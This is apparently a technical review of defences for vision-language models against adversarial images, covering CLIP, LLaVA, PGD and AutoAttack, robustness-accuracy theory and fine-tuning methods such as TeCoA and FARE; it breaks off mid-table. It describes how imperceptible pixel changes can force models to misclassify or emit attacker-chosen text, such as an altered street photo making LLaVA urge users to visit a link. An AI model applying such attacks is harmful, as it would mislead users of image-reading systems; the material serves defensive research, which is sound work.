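# Adversarial training and diffusion purification as defences for vision-language models, and what they cost in generalisation

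## Vision-language models, adversarial images and the two defences

A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text. Some VLMs match pictures with phrases, while others take a picture and a question and write an answer. An attacker can compute a change to a picture's pixels that is too faint for a person to notice but makes either kind of model name the wrong object or describe a scene that is not there. Image classifiers have the same weakness, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The two main defences studied for VLMs are adversarial training and diffusion purification. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the model's training data until the model handles them correctly. Diffusion purification cleans each incoming picture with an image-generating network, without changing the model. Each defence reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, adds computing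 time or requires more training data. Researchers have also tuned both defences on particular datasets and attacks, so it is unclear how well they work on others.

### How CLIP connects images and text

Much of this research studies attacks on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, and defences for it. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two networks, a vision encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder that turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Each training batch contains N = 32,768 pairs, which gives N² possible combinations of image and caption, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the N² −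 N false ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, and is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

The trained model can then sort pictures into classes that nobody trained it to recognise. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the picture goes to the class whose prompt embedding is closest to it in direction:

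$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\,\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here x is the image, φ is the vision encoder, t_k is the prompt for class k and ψ is the text encoder. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a scale factor and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The table shows this calculation for three classes, using invented cosines and a scale factor of 100, the largest that Radford and colleagues allowed.

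| Prompt | Cosine, original photo | Probability | Cosine, altered photo | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.27 | 99.3% | 0.22 | 11.9% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.22 | 0.7% | 0.24 | 88.1% |
| A photo of a car. | 0.15 | under 0.1% | 0.15 | under 0.1% |

The prompts and their embeddings are the same in both halves of the table. A small rotation of the image embedding, which is what an attacker aims for, is enough to change a near-certain prediction of "dog" to a fairly confident prediction of "cat".

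This procedure is called zero-shot classification. The term originally referred to recognising object categories absent from training, but Radford and colleagues use it more broadly for performance on datasets the model has not trained on. Their best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. It did poorly on satellite images, tumour detection, traffic signs and counting objects. CLIP's accuracy therefore varies across datasets even without a defence, and adding one may lower it further.

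### From CLIP to models that answer in words

A large VLM places a vision encoder in front of a language model. The usual example is LLaVA, an open model from 2023. In the design described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), CLIP's vision encoder turns the image into features Z, and a trained matrix W converts these into H = WZ, a sequence of vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes those vectors together with the words of the question and generates a reply. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and moved to a CLIP encoder that accepts images of 336 × 336 pixels. The resulting model, LLaVA-1.5, turns one image into 576 vectors, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats a strong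 frozen encoder, a shallow connector and a language model as a basic template.

A frozen encoder's weights stay fixed while developers train the rest of the system, so several systems can contain the same CLIP weights. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another open large VLM, both rely on the original CLIP encoder despite having different language models. Neither language model receives the pixels, so neither can correct a wrong embedding. For this reason, Mao and Yang (2023) call CLIP a "single point of failure" in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*.

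There is some direct evidence that an attack on one encoder carries over to other systems. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced a purification method, DiffCAP, and tested it on MiniGPT-4, a VLM with 13 billion parameters. They used stand-in CLIP encoders to compute altered images, to try to make MiniGPT-4 produce a sentence of the attacker's choice. Without a defence, the attack raised the similarity between the model's answers and the chosen sentences from 0.42 to 0.73. The shared encoder also helps the defender, because a hardened CLIP can replace the original in every system built on it. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else.

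### Adversarial images, budgets and the attacks that find them

Finding an adversarial example is a constrained maximisation. Given an image x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where f is the model and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The expression ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. The altered image must also remain a valid image, with no value below black or above full brightness. The attack succeeds if the model no longer answers y.

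Digital images usually store each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to four levels in either direction, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The budget does not limit how many values change, so the attacker may shift all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, each in whichever direction does the most damage. Budgets in this literature run from 1/255 to 16/255, and results at different budgets are not comparable.

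The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it central to both attack and defence. The attacker starts from the original picture or a random point within the budget, and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to make the answer worse. The attacker moves every value a small step in that direction, pulls any value that has left the permitted range back into it (the "projection"), and repeats the process, typically ten to a hundred times.

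Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust this procedure. On two small image datasets, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resisted PGD would also resist any other gradient-based attack.

PGD often makes a defence look better than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces this to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which each research team picks for itself. The other is the usual loss. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided the outputs of one such classifier by a constant,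 which made PGD work much better without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

Croce and Hein's replacement for standard PGD, Auto-PGD, begins with large steps. At intervals, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the most damaging image found so far. AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks, one of which, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

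### How badly undefended models fail

The smallest of these perturbation limits is enough to make CLIP misclassify almost every image. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports results on nine classification datasets under ten steps of PGD with a limit of 1/255, or one brightness level. CLIP's average accuracy across the nine falls from 59.6% to 2.4%, and its accuracy on photographs of pet breeds falls from 87.4% to 1.0%.

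A large VLM outputs free text, so the attacker maximises a loss computed from several human-written captions. Schlarmann and colleagues first run 100 steps of Auto-PGD at low numerical precision, then run a more compute-intensive, high-precision attack on the pictures whose captions are not yet badly degraded. Fu and colleagues use the same kind of attack to test DiffCAP on 500 pictures of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. The caption score of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters drops from 115.5 to 4.0 at a budget of 2/255 and to 3.1 at 4/255. These figures and the DiffCAP paper's other undefended results match those in *Robust CLIP* to the decimal, so the two sets should count as one measurement.

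The score is CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with what several people wrote about the same picture. The metric, defined in *CIDEr* (2014), breaks captions into phrases of one to four words, gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset, and takes the average cosine similarity between the model's caption and each human one. It is not a percentage. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) scored one additional human caption per picture against five others, and people reached 0.854, or 85.4 on the scale used here. LLaVA's 115.5 means that its captions are closer to the common wording, not that it describes pictures better than people do. COCO is also familiar to the model, because its instruction data came partly from COCO captions. A score of 3.1 means that a model's captions share almost no informative phrases with any of the human ones.

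An attacker can also choose the model's output. In one demonstration, Schlarmann and colleagues altered a photograph of a busy city street so that LLaVA responds by telling the user to visit a web link. The altered photograph looks the same as the original.

### The two defences and how to score them

Early forms of adversarial training added pictures from a simple one-step attack to the training data. Mądry and colleagues replaced this attack with the stronger PGD attack, and most later work builds on their version. At each training step, an attack such as PGD produces the most damaging version of each picture it can find, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on those versions. For VLMs, this usually means adversarial fine-tuning, a short run of this training on an already trained CLIP vision encoder, using ImageNet pictures. Adversarial pretraining,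 which uses adversarial examples from the start on web-scale data, takes much more compute. Both methods build the defence into the weights, so the model takes no longer to answer a question than before.

Diffusion purification cleans a picture before it reaches the classifier or VLM, which needs no retraining. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced it under the name DiffPure. The method adds enough random noise to hide the attacker's pattern, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The main setting is the noise level t, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise). Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases what the picture showed. The purifier has to run on every picture, whether or not it has been attacked.

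Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget. Any robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because a better attack may lower it. A defence's clean accuracy drop is the number of percentage points by which adding it reduces clean accuracy. On the pet photographs in Fu and Zhang's table, FARE, the fine-tuning method of Schlarmann and colleagues, raises CLIP's robust accuracy from 1.0% to 31.1% and lowers its clean accuracy from 87.4% to 79.4%, a clean accuracy drop of 8.0 points.

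### What the attacker knows

Security researchers classify attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, as the US standards agency does in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)). For these two defences, what matters most is whether the attacker knows about the defence. A defence-unaware attacker knows the model, including its weights, but does not know that a purifier processes the image first. Researchers usually call this setting "grey-box". A defence-aware attacker also knows the purifier and optimises the image so that the attack still works after purification. Researchers call such attacks "adaptive" or "white-box".

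Whether an attack accounts for the defence rarely matters as a separate question for adversarial training, because the defence is in the model's weights and any attacker who computes gradients through the model is already attacking it. With purification, an attacker who computes gradients only through the model does not account for the purifier. A results table can list both kinds of test under one heading. In the DiffCAP comparison on COCO at 4/255, LLaVA scores 40.9 CIDEr with a FARE-hardened encoder and 105.0 with DiffPure. The attack on FARE used gradients through the hardened encoder, while the attack on DiffPure did not account for the purifier, as Fu and colleagues state. The 64-point gap therefore reflects both the quality of the defences and this difference between the attacks, and the table alone cannot separate the two effects.

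### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Papers on both defences claim good generalisation or complain about its absence, and they do not all mean the same thing.

One meaning of generalisation is clean accuracy on new datasets. A CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet may lose some of its ability to recognise aircraft or flowers in ordinary photographs. Xu and Sun (2025) mean this loss when they describe a conflict between robustness and generalisation in *Navigating the Trade-off*.

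Another is robustness on new datasets, which many papers call zero-shot robustness. A model has this if training it to withstand attacks on ImageNet pictures also helps it withstand attacks on other kinds of pictures. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) aims for this, training on ImageNet and testing on 16 other datasets.

Generalisation can also mean robustness to new attacks, which may allow larger changes to the image than in training, limit the changes differently, or find them by a different method. Nie and colleagues call these "unseen threats" and argue that most adversarially trained models resist only the attack they were trained on.

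Whether one defence generalises better than another can depend on whether generalisation means robustness or clean accuracy on a new dataset. TeCoA, an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP on labelled ImageNet pictures, has higher robust accuracy than FARE on the pet photographs in Fu and Zhang's table (38.4% against 31.1%), but much lower clean accuracy (62.1% against 79.4%).

Nie and colleagues expect purification to cope with unfamiliar attacks because the diffusion model is trained without reference to any attack or classifier. That reasoning does not apply to unfamiliar images. The diffusion model learned what images look like from its own training set, and it may restore a satellite image or a page of text less faithfully than the kind of photograph it was trained on.

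## Why robustness can cost accuracy and need more data

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups studied why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and needs more images than ordinary training, mostly using synthetic datasets simple enough to analyse exactly. In some of their results, the accuracy loss comes from the data itself, so no training method can avoid it. In others, it appears to come from too few training examples or weak training methods, both of which researchers can address.

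### A dataset where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a dataset with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so on its own it reveals almost nothing about the class. But if η is at least 3/√d, the sign of the average of all d weak features matches y more than 99% of the time. With p = 0.95, the strong feature matches y only 95% of the time, so ordinary training favours the weak features.

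An attacker with a budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which makes the weak features look like those of the other class. Suppose there are 150,528 of them, as many as there are values in a 224 × 224 colour image. Then η is about 0.008, and a shift of about 0.015 per feature, small compared with the natural spread of 1, lowers the averaging classifier's accuracy from over 99% to under 1%.

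Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces a version of this problem. If its clean accuracy is 1 − e, then against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

When p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (e = 0.01) has a robust accuracy of at most 0.01 × 19 = 19%.

The 19% comes from counting the examples in which the strong and weak features disagree. An attacked example of class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. It looks just like an unaltered example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier has to treat the two alike. Such misleading examples make up 5% of the ordinary data, so a classifier with a total error of 1% can get at most a fifth of them wrong. Getting one wrong means following the strong feature, so the classifier does this in at most a fifth of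 the cases where the strong and weak features disagree. Under attack they disagree in 95% of examples, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of these right, which is 19% of all examples. In the other 5%, every feature points to the wrong class.

At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore raises the maximum robust accuracy from 19% to 95%. More data would not help, because the most accurate classifier on this dataset is not robust. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. Except in one special case, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

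Tsipras and colleagues found that, on real images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples but lowered it when the full datasets were used. The gain was clearest on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and occurred because the altered images served as extra training data.

### When robustness needs more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied a different dataset, on which a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but such a classifier is hard to learn. An example of class y is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers, each typically about 1 in size. The noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The theorem allows σ to grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so in high dimensions the noise in any one coordinate can be much larger than the signal.

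One labelled example is still enough for ordinary classification. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier, which with high probability has an error of at most 1%. For a robust error that low, the number of examples n that a learner needs lies between two limits:

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\;n\;\le\;c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

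The constants c and c′ do not depend on d, and the budget ε is at most 1/4. The lower bound on the number of examples holds for every learning algorithm. With fewer examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The square root comes from noise in the learned weights. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to about σ/√n. On a new example, the correct class scores about d, the sum of d small contributions. An attacker who pushes every coordinate against its weight can reduce that score by roughly ε × d × σ/√n. The attack fails if the reduction is less than d, which requires n to exceed ε²σ². Since σ grows as d^(1/4), the required n grows as √d for a fixed ε.

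For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388. This shows how the requirement grows with image size, but not how many images are required, because the theorem leaves the constants unspecified. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels and a √d of 55. Moving from that size to 224 × 224 raises the upper limit sevenfold at the same budget. In this model, one example is also enough for robustness when the budget is below ¼·d^(−1/4), or about 0.013 for the larger images.

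The result also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second dataset in which every value is either +1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. This shortcut does not work for photographs. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%.

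### How TRADES sets the balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, a form of adversarial training that many later defences use. It starts from an exact split of the robust error:

$$R_{\text{robust}}=R_{\text{ordinary}}+R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The ordinary error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can make it get wrong with a change within the budget. These images lie close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes.

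Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training minimises one loss, measured on the attacked images. TRADES minimises two:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and for its attacked version, whether or not the answer is correct. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight for a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and 20 steps of PGD. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

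| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

As the weight rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0. On MNIST, clean accuracy changed by only about a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights.

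Both errors in the split could in principle be zero, so the split alone does not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues gave an example where they cannot both be zero. Points lie on a line divided into intervals as wide as the attacker's budget, and the class alternates from one interval to the next. A classifier that learns these intervals has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100%, because the two classes touch and an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures.

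### Real image classes do not touch

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes in four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 54 brightness levels apart (0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the usual attack budget is 8 levels. In SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the distance is 24 levels once three duplicate or very noisy examples are removed. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are also well separated.

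If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to a budget of r. Yang and colleagues proved this by constructing one that assigns each image to the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it stays within r of its own class and more than r from the rest, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

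The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and the two classes therefore overlap. The bound applies only to perturbation budgets of at least 2η, the distance between the class means. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. Two unrelated photographs will almost always differ by 54 levels in some pixel, whatever they show, so the distances say little about how hard the classes are to learn. The nearest-class classifier also requires knowing every image in each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets and that their result does not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. Their argument does show that touching or overlapping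 classes cannot account for the accuracy lost on these benchmarks.

Their experiments point to poor generalisation from training to test images. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training reached 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images and 83.5% on the test images. Its robust accuracy was 50 points lower on the test images than on the training images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped most on SVHN, where it raised one TRADES model's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved TRADES but slightly lowered the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training.

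Another explanation is that the networks are too simple, because a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes this argument to the theorist Preetum Nakkiran. The question remains open. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the trade-off hard to handle and lists several competing explanations.

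### What more data did for small-image classifiers

If a shortage of examples causes part of the loss, extra data should raise both clean and robust accuracy. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed that the extra examples need no labels in Schmidt and colleagues' model. They also tested this on CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection to its 50,000 training images. They used an ordinary classifier to predict the missing labels, then trained a second network on all the images with the TRADES loss. Its robust accuracy was 62.5% at 8/255 and its clean accuracy 89.7%, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the original TRADES model. AutoAttack later reduced its robust accuracy to 59.5%.

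On SVHN, robust accuracy was 86.0% with guessed labels, almost as high as the 86.4% with real ones. The extra images still did not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier trained with the same 500,000 extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, 6.7 points more than the robust classifier, but its robust accuracy was 0%.

Later teams generated the extra images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used a diffusion model to produce 50 million images for CIFAR-10. The diffusion model only supplies training data and isn't used when the classifier runs, so this is not purification. The classifier reached 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% under AutoAttack. An earlier model with the same architecture, trained without generated images, had reached 85.3% and 57.1%, though the training methods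 also differed.

The diffusion model for CIFAR-10 was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gain did not require new photographs. The source of the generated images mattered more on Tiny ImageNet. Robust accuracy there was 23.4% with a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet, about two points above an earlier model trained without generated data, and 31.3% with a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet.

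Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted curves that predict the loss from network size, number of images and image quality. They then used the curves to train a larger model, which reached 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 73.7% under AutoAttack. The curves also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips.

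Part of the ceiling on accuracy comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model misclassified. From their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, and some clearly showed a different one. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%. The human sample is tiny, but the finding complicates the separation argument, because Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier would keep the original label even where people now see something else.

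Progress on this benchmark has since slowed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first on CIFAR-10. A later modification of that model appeared to reach 75.3% robust accuracy, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Wang and colleagues' model still ranks first, with 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy.

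The best robust model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still about six points below that of ordinary classifiers, which reach nearly 100%. Such gaps also reflect differences in architecture, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models.

More training data does not always help. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses training examples whose useful feature is weaker than the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. In its simple model, adding more of these examples raises clean accuracy on similar test examples but lowers robust accuracy.

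Scaling results for text classifiers are more encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training spam classifiers of different sizes needed before attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. The amount needed fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. When the training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target.

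### What remains open for zero-shot models

These theorems and image experiments concern classifiers with fixed classes, tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. CLIP has no fixed classes, and every new list of prompts changes its decision boundaries. Its boundary error therefore depends on the prompts as well as the encoder, and a low boundary error on ImageNet's classes does not guarantee a low one on pet breeds. An attack that rotates an image embedding by a small angle may leave "dog" ahead of "car" but put "beagle" behind "basset hound", because similar prompts tend to have similar embeddings.

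The separation argument only partly applies to zero-shot classification. The pet breeds in a dataset may well be far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. But the nearest-class construction needs images of every breed, which zero-shot classification doesn't use. The proof also doesn't imply that adversarial training on ImageNet would produce such a classifier. That training could even make breed classification worse if it suppresses weak features that contribute little on ImageNet but distinguish one breed from another.

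It is also unclear how to count CLIP's training data. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, none of them attacked, and adversarial fine-tuning adds attacked versions of far fewer images, usually from ImageNet. Carmon and colleagues' results suggest that a lack of images for adversarial training matters more than a lack of labels, which is one argument for adversarial pretraining on web-scale data. However, they chose extra images that resembled CIFAR-10. In their theoretical model, if only half of the extra examples are relevant to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones. The developers of a zero-shot model do not know in advance which images will be relevant.

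## How adversarial fine-tuning changes a CLIP encoder

Adversarial fine-tuning normally changes only CLIP's vision encoder. The text encoder stays frozen, so prompt embeddings don't change, and the vision encoder must learn to place an attacked image near the prompts that suit the original image. The methods differ mainly in the training target for the attacked image. TeCoA uses the text of the image's label, while FARE uses the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered image. Most later methods combine or replace these targets to keep more of CLIP's accuracy on other datasets.

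### One training step

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both TeCoA and FARE encoders with the same procedure. One step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 ImageNet pictures.
2. Run ten steps of PGD against the encoder in its current state, with a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 2/255 or 4/255.
3. Pass the altered pictures through the encoder and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the encoder's weights to lower that loss.

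The next batch needs a new attack, because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer work. In symbols, training looks for the encoder

$$\phi_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\sum_{i}\;\max_{\|z_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\phi,z_i)$$

where x_i is a training picture and z_i its altered version. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the weight updates carry out the outer minimisation.

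Each batch takes eleven forward and backward passes, ten for the attack and one to update the weights. Two epochs on ImageNet therefore take about 28 million image passes. CLIP's original training took 12.8 billion (400 million images, 32 times each), so the fine-tuning adds about 0.2% to that total.

The simplest way to trade clean accuracy for robustness is to change the perturbation budget used in training. The original CLIP has a clean accuracy of 74.9% on ImageNet, which falls to 74.2% with FARE trained at 2/255 and 70.4% with FARE trained at 4/255. The larger budget gives better protection against targeted attacks, which try to force a particular output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, each on 25 pictures, using 10,000 attack steps at 4/255. The attack succeeded every time with the original encoder, in 2.0% of cases with FARE trained at 2/255,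 and never with FARE trained at 4/255.

### TeCoA matches attacked images to class names

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a classifier to output the right class number. According to Xu and Sun, applying this to CLIP destroys its zero-shot ability, because the vision encoder no longer has any reason to stay aligned with the text encoder. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA, which puts the text back into the loss:

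$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi,z,y)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(s\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))\big)}$$

Here t_y is the prompt for the correct class, the sum runs over the prompts for all ImageNet classes, and s is CLIP's scale factor. The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives the correct class. In the invented example of the dog photograph, the attack lowered that probability from 99.3% to 11.9%, which raised the loss from 0.007 to 2.13. Training lowers the loss by turning the attacked image's embedding back towards "A photo of a dog." and away from the other prompts.

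Because TeCoA uses labels, it also works as ordinary supervised training on ImageNet. The TeCoA encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 2/255 reached 80.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet, higher than the original CLIP's. Its robust accuracy at the same budget was 62.3%, against 46.1% for FARE.

The loss does not directly constrain anything outside ImageNet's class list. An embedding can move relative to the prompt for a flower species or a car model without penalty, as long as the ImageNet classes stay in the right order. The embedding's length does not affect the loss either, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. If training tripled the length of every image embedding, zero-shot classification would give the same answers, but LLaVA's connector would receive vectors three times as long as those it was trained on.

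Encoders called TeCoA differ considerably in quality. Mao and colleagues trained theirs with two PGD steps, ten epochs (rounds through the data) and a budget of 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the same small encoder at the same budget, but with ten PGD steps, two epochs and a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 54.6% to 70.3% and robust accuracy from 35.8% to 53.2%, while average robust accuracy on 13 other datasets stayed at 38.2%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* adopts the newer settings, but other papers keep the old ones, so a comparison with "TeCoA" means little without the training settings.

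### FARE keeps the original embedding

FARE stands for Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings. It uses neither labels nor the text encoder. For each picture x, the frozen original encoder φ₀ computes an embedding, and this becomes the target for every altered version of x:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attack searches for the picture within the budget whose embedding lies furthest from the original embedding, in any direction. Training then pulls that embedding back towards the original. The unaltered picture is also within the budget, so lowering the maximum distance also limits how far the clean embedding can drift. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would give each clean training picture, and every attacked version of it within the budget, the same embedding that the old encoder gave the clean picture.

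Schlarmann and colleagues proved that a small drift also protects zero-shot classification. For any text t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}$$

This bound holds for every prompt, including classes that never appear in ImageNet. However, CLIP often separates classes by small differences in cosine. In the invented example, the cosine for "dog" was 0.05 higher than for "cat", so their order is safe if each cosine changes by less than 0.025. The bound guarantees changes that small only if the embedding moves by less than 1.25% of its length. This makes keeping the embedding fixed a sensible aim, but it does not show that FARE keeps it close enough.

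Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far the embeddings move in practice, using the squared distance from the original clean embedding on 500 ImageNet validation images. The attack had a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | Average squared distance, clean picture | Average squared distance, attacked picture |
|---|---|---|
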